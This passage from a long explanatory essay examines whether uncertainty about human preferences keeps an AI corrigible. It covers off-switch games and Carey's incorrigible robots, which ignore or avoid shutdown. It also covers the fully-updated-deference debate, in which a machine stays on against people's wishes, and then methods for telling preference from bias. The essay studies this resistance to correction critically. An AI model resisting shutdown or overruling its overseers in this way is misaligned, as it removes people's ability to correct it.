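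A designer could make a robot defer more by making it less certain. But in simulations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty gave it a stronger reason to wait but made it less useful, especially when it had many actions to choose from. The confident learner at the counter is too certain, but to correct this, its designer would have to realize that temptation is possible.

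### Misleading answers

In Neth's main example, an assistant called Rob is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob believes the booking is worth between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is therefore worth 40 on average. If Rob defers to Alice and she answers correctly, there is a 90% chance she approves, and in those cases the booking is worth 45 on average. Deferring is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, so Rob should ask.

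Now suppose that with probability ε, Alice's answer is the opposite of what she really prefers. Rob may have misheard her, or she may be lying, perhaps to herself. The value of deferring becomes

0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1 × ε × 5 = 40.5 − 41ε

This falls below 40 once ε exceeds 0.5/41, or about 1.2%. If Rob thinks more than about one answer in 80 is misleading, it does better by booking without asking.

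In general, Rob's gain from deferring is the value of a perfect answer minus ε times the average size of U, ignoring its sign. The same formula gives the limits for the learners at the counter:

| Machine | Value of a perfect answer | Share of misleading answers at which it stops deferring |
|---|---|---|
| Rob, with the hotel | 0.5 | 1.2% |
| Learner with odds of 3 to 1 on liking over temptation | 0.153 | 13% |
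| Learner that assumes no temptation, after 10 choices | 0.013 | 0.9% |
| The same learner, after 100 choices | 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | About 1 in 2 billion |

No channel between a person and a machine is reliable enough to meet the last of these limits.

Rob's refusal to defer is consistent with Good's theorem, which guarantees only that he has nothing to lose by hearing Alice's answer. Neth distinguishes listening, where a machine hears the answer and then chooses freely, from deferring, where it has to follow the answer. At ε = 2%, deferring is worth 39.7. If Rob only listens and Alice says no, there is still a 16% chance that she would like the hotel, and booking it is worth 2.8 on average. Rob would therefore book the hotel whatever she said, so listening is worth 40, the same as not listening.

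Neth accepts that a machine should sometimes overrule a person who is probably mistaken, if the machine's prior is reasonable. But the off-switch game was meant to spare designers from specifying a person's reward correctly, and specifying the correct prior over rewards is presumably just as hard. A machine with a strange prior might be confident enough not to ask anyone before carrying out a climate plan that would turn the sky permanently orange.

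Neth also doubts that real machines would meet the conditions of Good's theorem. A machine that gives extra weight to the worst case, or uses ranges of probabilities instead of exact ones, can have reason to refuse free information. Exact Bayesian updating is also computationally intractable in general, so a machine can't be sure it will respond correctly to what it learns. These are real gaps in the proof, but the learner at the counter meets every condition and still stops asking.

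### More rounds and costly feedback

A machine is *corrigible* if it lets people correct it or shut it down. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* examines corrigibility in more realistic versions of the off-switch game. If the game lasts 100 rounds and the human tells the robot to shut down in the first, the robot learns that its first proposal was bad. It still has 99 rounds to find a better one, so it has a reason to stay on. Giving the human a third answer, "wait", can solve this, because an instruction to shut down then means that no other proposal is worth making either.

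The burden of giving feedback is harder to avoid. People judge small, simple actions more reliably than long plans, so a robot could ask before each step. But a household robot that asked before picking up every mug would be useless, and the best policy is usually to take some actions without asking. The post argues that such a robot may still be safe enough, because it would shut down if someone told it to. A reader commented that the serious failures come from a wrong model of people or a wrong prior, and that human error is not the main problem if the robot knows exactly how people err. The example of the learner at the counter supports this view, because knowing the strength of the temptation would be enough to correct the learner.

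### Obedience with the wrong features

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives an order at every step and decides whether to follow it. The paper measures the robot's *obedience*, the probability that it follows an order, and its *autonomy advantage*, the expected reward it gains over a robot that always obeys. A robot with a correct model never has a negative autonomy advantage. It obeys every order only if the human is perfectly rational. Otherwise, as it learns what the human wants, it increasingly follows only the orders that are best.

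The result changes when the robot's model is wrong. In the simulations, the human's reward depended on ten features of each action, and the robot inferred how much each one mattered. If its model left out some of these features, the robot obeyed less than it should have and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. If the model included irrelevant features, the robot obeyed more than it would have with the correct model but still did better than one that always obeyed.

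Suppose a caterer's robot knows the taste and price of each dessert but nothing about allergies. When the caterer orders fruit for a guest who can't eat eggs, no combination of taste and price explains the order, so the robot treats it as a mistake and serves cake. A robot whose model has more features can find a reward that makes the order sensible, even if some features are irrelevant. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend including too many features rather than too few.

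They also propose a test for missing features, using a robot that acts on the best-fitting reward rather than the posterior mean. After a single order, this robot should agree with the order if any reward in its model would make it the best choice. The robot obeys unconditionally for a trial period, ten orders in their experiment, and checks how often the reward it would infer from each order alone recommends that order. If this happens too rarely, its model is probably missing features, and the robot keeps obeying. In the simulations, this robot did better than the original when features were missing and just as well when none were.

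The test would not help the tempted person. A liking for cake explains their orders, so the robot would pass the test, and extra features would give it more ways to explain the temptation as a preference. The robots in Milli and colleagues' study also correctly assumed that the human was noisily rational. The researchers found that the best-fitting robot behaves the same way even if it misjudges how noisy the human is, but they did not test systematic biases.

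### Ignoring a shutdown command

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) constructs games in which a programming error removes a robot's reason to obey a shutdown command. The true reward for a risky action is 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and only the human knows which, so the action is worth either 2 or −50. A safe action is always worth 1. With 10% probability, the robot's reward function has a sign error, and the robot believes the risky action is worth 2 + 52θ.

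The faulty robot is uncertain about θ and updates its beliefs on what the human says, as it should in theory. But it expects the risky action to be worth either 2 or 54, both better than the safe action, so nothing the human says about θ can change which action it chooses. There is a 5% chance that the robot is faulty and θ is 1, which contributes −2.5 to the expected result. The other 95% of cases can contribute at most 1.9, so the human expects to lose whatever they do.

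Adding an off switch that the robot may choose to obey makes no difference. The faulty robot expects at least 2 from continuing and 0 from shutting down. Carey then considers several remedies:

- If a separate mechanism forces the robot to shut down on command, the human can recommend the safe action and shut down any robot that ignores the advice. The expected result rises to 0.9.
- If the robot can avoid situations in which the command works, the faulty robot does so, and the human again expects to lose.
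- If the robot gets a large reward for shutting down, it always shuts down, even when it is working properly, so it is useless.
- If shutting down earns the robot as much as it expected from continuing, it still avoids the switch when doing so brings even a tiny benefit.

The earlier theorems assume that the robot has the correct posterior, so they do not apply to these games. Carey also finds a weakness in Milli and colleagues' test. Suppose a robot can't distinguish a good action from a bad one and always performs the bad one. It sees the human repeatedly order what looks like a single action and predicts every order correctly, so it passes the test and keeps performing the bad action indefinitely. Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on a small module that programmers can verify rather than on the whole reward model being right, and that the robot must have no reason to avoid or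 remove the module.

A human can be temporarily unable to correct a robot even when the robot has no programming error. In an example from *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, a human and a robot are building one of two shapes and have one block each left to place. The first shape needs both blocks at the side, and the second needs one at the side and one on top. The human wants the first shape and places a block at the side. If the robot assumes the human is acting as if alone, it expects this move with certainty for the first shape and with 50% probability for the second, so seeing the move only doubles the odds of the first. A robot that initially gave the second shape a probability above two-thirds still thinks it is more likely and puts its own block on top. Placing a block on top would not have helped the human, because that would already make the wrong shape.

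In the paper's solution, the robot treats the human's move as a deliberate signal. A human who wanted the second shape would place the top block, because the robot would then know to add the side block. If the human places a block at the side instead, the robot can infer that they want the first shape. If the human is rational enough, a single move overcomes any prior short of certainty. This works only if the two possible goals call for different signals and the robot is right that the human is signaling. It would be wrong, for example, about someone who takes cake because it is tempting.

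### Fully updated deference

These examples are part of a longer dispute about whether uncertainty can keep a machine corrigible. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that it can't, and calls this the problem of *fully updated deference*. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains his objection and reports an exchange between him and Stuart Russell, one of the inventors of the off-switch game.

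In the essay's example, a machine thinks people want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples, each equally likely. It starts making blue paperclips, and someone rushes to switch it off. The machine concludes that blue paperclips were wrong. If it could only guess between the other two, make some of each or let itself be switched off, it might well choose the last, since people know what they want and would pursue it themselves. But it can also stay on, find out which of the two people prefer, and then produce that, which it estimates is better than shutting down. If people want none of the three, the machine never finds out, because its hypotheses don't include what they want.

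Yudkowsky adds that the machine has a reason to avoid being switched off even before it finishes learning, if it can foresee that it will eventually learn all it can and then act on the result.

Russell replies that the machine in the example is certain of something false, which could happen only if its designers had given every other possibility a probability of zero. A machine with a broad prior would stay uncertain, act cautiously and ask permission. Even staying on to observe is an action people might object to, so unless it were guaranteed to be harmless, the machine would have to ask about that too.

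The counter shows that a learner can be falsely certain without such a narrow prior. The confident learner's prior included the true value of d, and only its assumed planner was wrong. Russell's reply therefore requires a suitably broad set of planners as well as a broad prior over rewards.

Yudkowsky argues that a machine stops exploring when it no longer expects to find evidence that would resolve its remaining uncertainty, which may be long before it is certain. The learner with odds of 3 to 1 is in this position if it can observe only ordinary choices. A comment on *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain* makes the same point, that uncertainty about the reward matters only while there is more to learn about it. The learner would still value a more informative question, so its deference depends on whether such a question is available and whether the learner recognizes it.

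Russell also argues that if the machine's final reward were 0.1% different from the true one, people would probably be far better off than if they had relied on their own efforts. This is true because he defines the error by its consequences, so a 0.1% difference means that maximizing the reward gives people 99.9% of the value they could have had. But Skalse and Abate showed that a small error in the assumed planner can reverse a reward's ranking of policies, so a nearly correct model of people does not guarantee a nearly optimal result.

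Other defenders of reward uncertainty argue that a machine with a correct posterior does not need to defer. Suppose the true reward is among its hypotheses, its model of people is right, and it has learned all it can. If it concludes that shutting down would leave people worse off, it is probably correct, and a person who tries to switch it off is probably making a mistake. On this view, the refusal to shut down in Yudkowsky's example is harmful only because the prior excluded what people wanted. That error would be dangerous in any machine that acted on it, whether or not the machine was uncertain about its reward.

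Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replies that this defense assumes away the problem that corrigibility was supposed to solve. Many researchers want a machine that accepts correction because they expect its prior to be wrong, or expect people's behavior to leave their values undetermined. If uncertainty keeps a machine safe only when its posterior settles on the right values, designers still have to find a learning procedure that would reach those values with unlimited data. Christiano therefore thinks the objection defeats the hope that uncertainty would make such a procedure unnecessary.

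A machine with a correct posterior could safely stop deferring, as the defense says, but the posterior doesn't show whether it is correct. Suppose two learners at the counter assume there is no temptation, and only the first is right. Both can calculate the same negligible value for asking another question, though only the second needs correcting.

Christiano is more hopeful about the period before that limit. By his account, Russell accepts that inferring people's values may be very hard in the limit, but thinks cognitive science could advance quickly enough for machines to act on a good current model of human errors. Christiano finds this plausible if the approach has to last only a short time or if AI does much of the cognitive science. He also thinks a machine might learn that people want to be able to correct it without first learning everything else they value.

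## What can separate preference from bias

Christiano's more hopeful scenario needs a good model of human errors. Researchers have tried to get one by writing down known biases, learning the planner from data, waiting for people's mistakes to fade, running experiments on people, and asking them questions. Since any reward can explain any behavior under some planner, each method has to assume something that behavior alone cannot confirm, though some of these assumptions are much easier to accept than others. Armstrong and Mindermann compare the need for such assumptions to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without a further premise.

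### Modeling biases by name

The most direct remedy is to add a known bias to the assumed planner. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) does this for false beliefs and for *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a reward d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its value. This fraction falls steeply at first and then levels off, so hyperbolic discounting, like present bias, can lead people to make plans and then abandon them.

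People with this bias differ in whether they see it coming. A *naive* person expects to keep today's priorities, while a *sophisticated* person correctly predicts the change of mind. In the main example, someone walks through a small grid of streets to find lunch, and the shortest route to a vegetarian cafe passes a donut shop. Suppose a donut is worth 10 on arrival and −8 one step later, while the cafe is worth nothing on arrival and 6 one step later. The cafe is better overall, by 6 to 2. With k = 1, the person compares them as follows:

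- At the start, with the donut shop 6 steps away and the cafe 9, the donut counts as 10/7 − 8/8 = 0.43 and the cafe as 6/11 = 0.55. The naive person sets off for the cafe.
- At the door of the donut shop, the donut counts as 10 − 8/2 = 6 and the cafe, 3 steps away, as 6/5 = 1.2. The naive person goes in.
- The sophisticated person foresees this at the start. A detour that avoids the shop and adds 2 steps makes the cafe count as 6/13 = 0.46, which still beats 0.43, so they take the detour.

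A learner that assumes ordinary noise has trouble explaining the naive person's walk. The donut shop has another branch closer to the start, so someone who only wanted a donut would have gone there. Evans and colleagues give their learner a prior over rewards, beliefs, noise, discount strength and type of person, and it infers them all together. From the naive walk it concludes that the person is either very noisy or naive. If the person is naive, the cafe must be worth more than the donut, but not so much more that the person would have resisted the donut. If a noodle shop along the way is closed, there is a third explanation, which is that the person wanted noodles and didn't know the shop was closed.

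Evans and colleagues then asked people to interpret the same walks. In one experiment, 120 people saw the walker go to the cafe twice, then rated four explanations of a new walk. The highest-rated explanation was that the walker gave in to temptation on the naive walk and avoided it on the detour. In another, 71 people wrote their own explanations without having seen any earlier walks. The model's three highest-ranked explanations were also the three that people gave most often, though false beliefs and simple preferences ranked above temptation in both cases. In the last experiment, 50 people saw the walker choose donuts twice and the cafe once. The model gave a 59% probability that the walker preferred the cafe, and 54% of the people thought so too. A learner that assumed no bias would have inferred a preference for donuts.

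The 54% is weak evidence, because its margin of error includes 50%. The experiments also use other people's judgment as the standard of correctness, since the walker was imaginary and had no real preference to check against. Evans and colleagues justify this by saying that people are experts at reading each other in simple, familiar situations. They list finding another standard as a priority for later work.

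Even a learner that knows the bias exactly may not be able to infer what is best for the person. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, show that the behavior of hyperbolic discounters generally does not determine which policy is best for them. In the counter example, suppose the learner knows that the person counts a loss one step later at half its value, and sees them take cake 80% of the time. Cake might taste better than fruit by 2.386 and lead to a loss of 2 in the afternoon, or taste better by 3.386 and lead to a loss of 4. In both cases, the log odds of taking cake are 1.386. If the afternoon loss is counted in full, cake is better than fruit by 0.386 in the first case and worse by 0.614 in the second.

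As the simulated driving task showed, a known bias can also help a learner infer rewards. In another example from *Human irrationality*, a person stands near a hole, with one reward above and another below. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so their behavior reveals nothing about the rewards. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward.

### Learning the planner from data

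A list of named biases does harm if it contains the wrong one. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, describe a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several late nights. The student underestimated how long the work would take, a bias called the planning fallacy. A learner that knows only about hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys writing through the night, and delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

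Shah and colleagues therefore tried to learn the planner itself. They used a neural network that takes a map and a reward and produces a policy. If the reward is known, training can adjust the network until it reproduces the person's behavior. If the network is fixed, the same method can adjust the reward instead. Since adjusting both freely would run into the impossibility theorem, they assumed that the person plans in the same way in all sufficiently similar tasks, and added one of two further assumptions:

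- Someone knows the person's reward in some of the tasks. The network learns the planner from those and then infers the reward in the rest.
- The person is close to optimal. The network first learns to imitate a simulated optimal agent, then infers rewards, and finally adjusts the planner and the rewards together.

They tested both routes on simulated demonstrators in 14-by-14 mazes with seven rewarded squares. Two of the five biases were naive and sophisticated hyperbolic discounting. The others were short-sightedness, overconfidence that a move would have its likeliest result, and underconfidence about the same thing. With an unbiased demonstrator added, and a noisy version of each, there were twelve in all. The score was the true reward that a machine would earn by pursuing the inferred one, as a share of the most it could earn:

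| How the learner modeled the demonstrator | Average score |
|---|---|
| Learned the planner from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learned the planner from a near-optimal start | 86.4% |
| Assumed Boltzmann rationality | 79.7% |
| Assumed an optimal planner | 67.0% |

All four learners used the same kind of network, so the table isolates the benefit of learning the bias. The benefit was greatest for demonstrators that were both noisy and inconsistent over time. When the demonstrator was a noisy naive discounter, the learner with known rewards scored 98.5% and the one that assumed Boltzmann rationality scored 77.3%.

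The network was also an imprecise planner. When the demonstrator was unbiased, a learner that replaced the network with an exact calculation scored 98.1%, while both learned planners scored about 87%. The exact learner did better even for most of the biased demonstrators that were not noisy, although it did not account for their biases. Shah and colleagues concluded that the network lost far more through imprecision than it gained by learning the bias. That seems slightly too harsh on their method, because the exact learner scored only 9% with a noisy overconfident demonstrator and averaged 72% over all twelve demonstrators. Neural networks have also improved greatly since 2019, so the loss of precision may now be small, while the assumptions are a more lasting difficulty.

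Without the near-optimal start, the average score fell to about 3%. Yet this version was the best at predicting what the demonstrator would do in new mazes with the same rewards. It predicted 72% of an unbiased demonstrator's moves, against 64% for the version with the near-optimal start. Someone choosing between the two by how well they predicted behavior would therefore have picked the one whose inferred reward was almost useless.

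At the counter, the near-optimal start alone would determine the answer. The learner starts with a planner without temptation and fits the reward, which gives d = 1.386. This planner and reward already explain the choices perfectly, so the last step has no error to correct and the learner never discovers the temptation. More tasks would help only if a planner without temptation failed to fit some of them.

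Known rewards would help more. If the learner were told that this person prefers fruit by 0.614, it could work out that the temptation is 2 and subtract it at every other dessert counter. But any error in the reward it is given carries over in full. If it were told instead that the person prefers cake by 0.386, it would estimate the temptation at 1 and overrate cake by 1 everywhere else. Shah and colleagues also call their assumption that the planner is the same across tasks very strong, because people may have different biases in different kinds of task.

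### Waiting for people to learn

People correct some of their mistakes through experience. A new user of a film service may try several genres before finding out that they like thrillers, and a learner could wait until then to infer their preferences. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) prove results about what an observer can infer from someone who is still finding out what they like.

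The first assumption is only that the person's average loss per choice shrinks toward zero. An observer can then learn which action is best by copying whatever the person did last. If the same choice repeats and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the observer's total loss is at most 1 more than the person's. The observer can't count on learning anything else about the reward. A person who always takes cake may care only about cake, or may like every dessert equally and take cake out of habit, so the observer can't tell how much the person will mind if the cake runs out.

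They can prove more about a person who chooses Boltzmann-rationally based on estimated rewards, if those estimates approach the true ones. The observer counts how often the person takes each action and finds the reward that would produce those frequencies. At the counter, this is the earlier calculation of d from the log odds, with no temptation. Early mistakes matter less as visits accumulate. Suppose b = 1 and a newcomer doesn't know which dessert is better. They take each half the time for 100 visits, then take cake 80% of the time. After 1,000 visits the overall share of cake is 77%, which gives an estimate of 1.21. After 10,000 visits it is 79.7%, and the estimate is 1.37. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a bound on the total error, which implies that the average error shrinks to zero if the person learns fast enough. This method relies on later choices outnumbering the early ones, whereas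 Giles and Chan's learner tries to interpret the early ones.

The guarantee depends on the person's estimates approaching the truth. A tempted fruit lover who takes cake 80% of the time forever also gives an estimate of 1.386. Waiting for the person to gain experience removes only the errors that experience corrects, so the learner still treats the rest as preferences. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that their model does not capture the limits of human rationality, since a perfectly Boltzmann-rational person has to know the value of every action exactly.

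### Experimenting on the person

Some biases prevent people from learning from experience at all. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a user who repeatedly chooses among several options, each with a fixed probability of success. The options could be restaurants, with a good meal as a success. The user keeps a belief about each option's success rate, draws a random guess from each belief, and picks the option with the highest guess. They update correctly on what they perceive, but their perception may be wrong. An observer sees the user's choices but not whether they succeed.

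With a *static* bias, the user perceives a good meal as good with probability u and a bad meal as good with probability v, whatever they expected. An option that really succeeds with probability μ then seems to succeed with probability

ν = uμ + v(1 − μ)

Biechy and colleagues prove that this user behaves exactly like an unbiased user whose options really do succeed with probabilities ν. The proof goes one choice at a time:

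1. Both users start with the same beliefs, so they have the same probability of choosing each option.
2. Whichever option they choose, both perceive a success with probability ν.
3. Users who have perceived the same results update to the same beliefs, so their next choices also have the same probabilities, and so on without end.

Every sequence of choices is equally likely from either user, so the observer's odds between them never change. No method that uses only the choices can tell them apart better than guessing. In simulations, statistical classifiers given up to 800 choices identified the biased user 50% of the time.

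How much this matters depends on u and v. If u is larger than v, better options still seem better, and the user ends up favoring the right one. One of the simulated cases had u = 0.3 and v = 0.8, which reverses the order. A restaurant that is good 90% of the time would seem good 35% of the time, and one that is good 20% of the time would seem good 70% of the time. The user would settle on the bad restaurant, and a learner that assumed the user's choices reflected their preferences would book it for them.

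*Confirmation bias* depends on what the user already believes. In the model, the user always notices successes, but the more confident they are in an option, the less likely they are to notice its failures. Such a user can get stuck on a worse option forever. In one simulation, they had lost 17 times as much as an unbiased user after 1,000 choices.

An observer can expose this bias by making an option fail. Suppose a user is moderately confident that an option succeeds about 83% of the time, and the observer makes it fail 16 times in a row. An unbiased user lowers the estimate to 23% and switches to another option, while a user who perceives every failure as a success raises it to 95% and stays. Biechy and colleagues prove that if the user starts out confident enough, a finite run of failures can tell the two kinds of user apart with any chosen accuracy.

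In the main simulation, 16 forced choices and failures in a row identified the bias with 95% accuracy, although the guarantee required 260. A gentler version let users choose freely and made the option fail only when they picked it. This took 27 rounds, but an unbiased user had only 9.6 failures on average because they soon stopped choosing the option.

These figures come from an extreme bias, with which the user at first notices only about one failure in 3,600. When Biechy and colleagues weakened the bias so that the user at first notices one failure in nine, the forced run took 24 rounds to reach the target, but the gentler test had not reached it after 600. Ordinary human biases are probably weaker still.

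Forced failures can also be uninformative. If v = 0, the user never mistakes a bad meal for a good one but misses some good ones. A biased and an unbiased user then perceive a forced failure the same way, so the odds between them do not change. If v is above zero, the two users perceive forced failures differently, but nobody has yet worked out how many forced failures it would take to tell them apart. It is also not known whether observation alone could reveal confirmation bias.

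The test depends on the observer knowing what kinds of user are possible. A person who returns to a restaurant after 16 bad meals may be unable to see that the meals are bad, or may go there to see the owner. The decision rule classifies the person as biased in either case. At the dessert counter, 16 bad cakes would probably put off both the cake lover and the tempted fruit lover, since neither is mistaken about how cake tastes.

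Biechy and colleagues don't recommend using the test on the public. They think even 16 failures in a row would make people frustrated or distrustful, and that systems should never fabricate outcomes. They want experiments to be consensual and low-stakes, rely on evidence the person can check, and stop once the expected information no longer justifies the burden. Annoyance would also spoil the data, because a person who quits in anger looks much like one who has learned from the failures. Finding a bias does not remove it or show that the person would be better off without it.

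### Choosing in advance

A less intrusive experiment changes only the time of the choice. The learner with odds of 3 to 1 on the cake lover over the tempted fruit lover could ask the person to place more orders, this time a week ahead, when there is no temptation. The cake lover would then order cake 80% of the time, and the fruit lover would order it 35% of the time.

Each cake ordered multiplies the odds on the cake lover by 0.8/0.351, or 2.28. Each fruit multiplies the odds on the fruit lover by 0.649/0.2, or 3.24. If the person really is the fruit lover, the average evidence from one order is

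0.649 × ln(0.649/0.2) + 0.351 × ln(0.351/0.8) = 0.47 nats

Ten orders give about 4.7 nats of evidence. Each nat multiplies the odds by e, so the ten orders multiply the odds on the fruit lover by about 115. This turns odds of 3 to 1 against the truth into 38 to 1 for it. Actual runs vary, and the odds on the fruit lover are 107 to 1 if three of the ten orders are cake and 14 to 1 if four are.

The learner would switch to fruit if the person ordered four cakes or fewer. This has a probability of 75% for the fruit lover and 0.6% for the cake lover, so the ten orders together are worth

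0.25 × 0.75 × 0.614 − 0.75 × 0.006 × 1.386 = 0.11 per serving

A perfect answer is worth 0.153, so ten orders capture about 70% of its value.

This assumes that the temptation is gone when the person orders a week ahead. Suppose half of it remains, because the person pictures the cake while filling in the form. The fruit lover then orders cake 60% of the time. Of the two rates the learner considers possible, 80% fits these orders slightly better than 35% does, so each additional order tends to move the learner away from the truth. This happens when more than about 0.97 of the original 2 units of temptation remain. The learner also has to assume that the person likes each dessert equally well on both occasions. The economists' work on preference reversals gives reason to doubt that.

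A careful learner might allow for a pull at both times and estimate each one. With b = 1, the two kinds of choice give

d + (pull at the counter) = 1.386

d + (pull a week ahead) = −0.614

Subtracting one from the other shows that the pull toward cake is stronger at the counter by 2. There are still three unknowns and only two equations, so d could be anything:

| Assumption | d | Better to stock |
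|---|---|---|
| No pull a week ahead | −0.614 | Fruit |
| No pull at the counter | 1.386 | Cake |
| Equal and opposite pulls | 0.386 | Cake |

The second row describes someone who enjoys cake but orders fruit in advance to seem disciplined. This person makes exactly the same choices as the tempted fruit lover on both occasions, so observing more choices would not distinguish them. We can choose the first row by treating the advance order as authoritative, but that is a normative assumption. Many people would find it reasonable for dessert, and more so for heroin, but they might reject it for someone who plans every evening to work late and then goes home to their children.

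Evans and colleagues make a similar choice in their model. They define the walker's preferences by undiscounted value, so the wish for a donut at the door of the shop counts as a distortion. The sophisticated walker's detour shows that, at the start of the walk, the walker was willing to take a longer route to overrule the choice they would make at the door, but it does not prove that this definition is right.

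### What people say about their mistakes

People also tell each other which of their choices were mistakes. Armstrong has suggested using such statements as a source of normative assumptions. In his view, these assumptions partly define a person's reward, rather than merely helping the learner find it. In practice, an assumption works like an extra update, or equivalently a change to the prior, that favors one planner-reward pair over another that predicts the same behavior.

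His first candidate is the ordinary feeling of regret. Suppose a person is given a sword or a phone at random, and says they are happy if they get the sword or unhappy if they get the phone. If the learner assumes that expressions of regret are accurate, it can conclude that the person prefers the sword, but not that the person is rational. The person might want the sword and want to lie about it, but tell the truth because they always act against their own aims. To make that explanation implausible, the learner has to see the person try to get the sword on several occasions. A preference for simple explanations then helps, because a person whose efforts always match their stated wishes is easier to describe as rational than as someone who keeps failing in ways that happen to match those wishes.

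Suppose a cake lover says "I wish I'd had the fruit" after 10% of cakes, and a fruit lover who gives in to temptation says it after 60%. Each remark multiplies the odds that the person prefers fruit by 6, so two remarks turn odds of 3 to 1 against into 12 to 1 in favor. But a cake lover who grew up feeling guilty about dessert might also say it after 60% of cakes, and then the remarks don't help the learner tell the two apart. The learner can't work out the right percentages from the remarks, because it needs those percentages to interpret them.

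Armstrong sees the same difficulty. People thank a formal relative for a present they dislike, so the assumption holds only in some contexts, and a full list of those contexts would be so complicated that simplicity could no longer do much to separate preference from bias. A machine that relied on regret alone might also try to minimize regret, perhaps by keeping people from finding out what they had missed. He suggests asking people which of their regrets are genuine, but their answers help only if the learner also assumes that they are accurate.

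Armstrong also considers how people recognize a bias. Almost everyone calls anchoring a mistake when an irrelevant number raises what someone offers for a product. If a seller's compliments raise the offer and insults lower it, this looks less like a mistake, and if the exchange is broadcast to the world, he would call it perfectly rational. The pattern of behavior is the same in all three cases. People judge it differently because they think a random number should not matter to anyone, while an insult may, and a public insult certainly does. On this view, a theory of rationality is largely a theory of what is irrelevant. One reader added that a person could in principle enjoy being anchored, and would then be paying for a pleasure. We rule this out because of what we know about what people care about.

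People already share some normative assumptions, and one way to use them is to label clear cases, such as anchoring, and train a system to extend the labels to new cases. Armstrong is unsure how well this would work. A few examples might be enough if all biases resembled anchoring, but racial bias, hindsight bias and the illusion of control seem very different from one another, and some of them may resemble preferences more than they resemble other biases. He would first teach the system to recognize the emotions and the stories about themselves that people consider important, and then have it learn from people's answers. He accepts that the system would still be learning from human answers, and that different cultures would resolve the hard cases differently.

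Another reader proposed comparing what people do with what they approve of. If both reflect the same preferences but different biases, any gap between them must come from bias. As with advance orders, the gap shows only how much the two biases differ, so any bias that affects both equally still looks like a preference. The reader expected a learner using this method to need fewer normative assumptions, but still some.

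Researchers can also try to change people's answers to fit the model. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) ran human studies to test whether people can be influenced to express preferences in the way a learning algorithm assumes. This could reduce misspecification without requiring researchers to learn how people normally choose. However, the influence must change only how people express their preferences, not the preferences themselves, and people's answers can't confirm that it does.

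In the Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), Armstrong proposes that the AI do most of the inferring, while people supply the assumptions, the definitions and the method for combining the results. For the person at the counter, one of those assumptions would determine whether the choice on the order form or the choice in front of the cake counts for more. The learner could ask the person to decide, but the answer may depend on when it asks. Someone who says on Monday that their advance orders should count may say the opposite in front of the cake.

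## Rules for asking that do not rely on a shrinking posterior

Until someone decides which of the person's choices should count, a learner at the counter has no good reason to be certain. It may stop asking anyway, because its posterior is too narrow or because seeing one more ordinary choice can't change what it does. Statisticians, economists and roboticists have proposed several designs that might keep a learner from treating a question as settled when the data don't settle it.

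### Keeping every prior

An ordinary Bayesian learner needs a prior for how the pull toward cake divides into liking and temptation, and the person's choices never revise that prior. Giacomini and Kitagawa (2021), in *Robust Bayesian Inference for Set-Identified Models*, avoid picking one. They keep a single prior for what the data can reveal, which at the counter is the sum d + t, and combine it with every possible prior for the rest. Bayes' rule then gives a class of posteriors, and the analyst reports ranges over that class, such as the range from the lowest posterior mean to the highest.

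Suppose the learner assumes only that temptation is between 0 and 2, and the person takes cake 80% of the time. Depending on the prior, the posterior mean of d ranges from −0.614 to 1.386, and the probability that the person prefers cake ranges from about 0% to 100%. After 100 choices, the interval from −1.10 to 1.88 has at least 95% probability under every prior in the class. After 10,000 choices, it shrinks to −0.66 to 1.44, and it can never be narrower than 2. A learner with one flat prior on temptation would report a 69% probability that the person prefers cake, which depends entirely on how that prior spreads temptation between 0 and 2. According to *Fast Posterior Sampling in Tightly Identified SVARs Using 'Soft' Sign Restrictions* (2026), robust methods have revealed the same problem in some economic applications, where much of the apparent information in the standard posterior came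 from the prior.

*Nonparametric Bayesian Inference for Partially Identified Discrete Response Models* gives a method for learning the identified set itself. The learner puts a prior only on the probability of each choice. For every plausible share of cake choices, it calculates the log odds and finds the values of d that fit, which run from the log odds minus 2 up to the log odds. The paper proves that if the model is right, the posterior for this set concentrates on the true set. The result also covers choice probabilities that vary with something continuous, such as the hours since the person last ate. The learner can safely become certain of the interval, because that doesn't make it certain of any point inside it.

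But the ranges may be too wide to be useful. *Estimation under Ambiguity* (Giacomini, Kitagawa and Uhlig, 2019) proposes a compromise between using one prior and using all of them. It starts from a benchmark prior and allows only priors within a chosen KL divergence of it. In slides on the same work, Giacomini and colleagues object that the full class is huge and includes unrealistic priors, such as one that treats an extreme scenario as certain.

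For example, suppose the benchmark prior gives 75% to a liking for cake (d = 1.386) and 25% to temptation (d = −0.614). Priors within a divergence of 0.1 from it give liking between 54% and 92%, and the learner stocks cake under all of them. The allowed divergence must reach about 0.43 before any allowed prior favors fruit. Someone has to choose that limit, and watching more ordinary choices won't help them choose it.

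### Asking until the worst case is tolerable

A range of posteriors does not determine what to stock. One cautious rule is to choose the action with the best worst-case value, but the result depends on which dessert is arbitrarily assigned a value of 0. If fruit is set to 0, cake is worth −0.614 at worst, so the learner stocks fruit. If cake is set to 0, fruit is worth −1.386 at worst, so the learner stocks cake. The observed choices are evidence only about the difference in value between the desserts, so neither convention is more correct.

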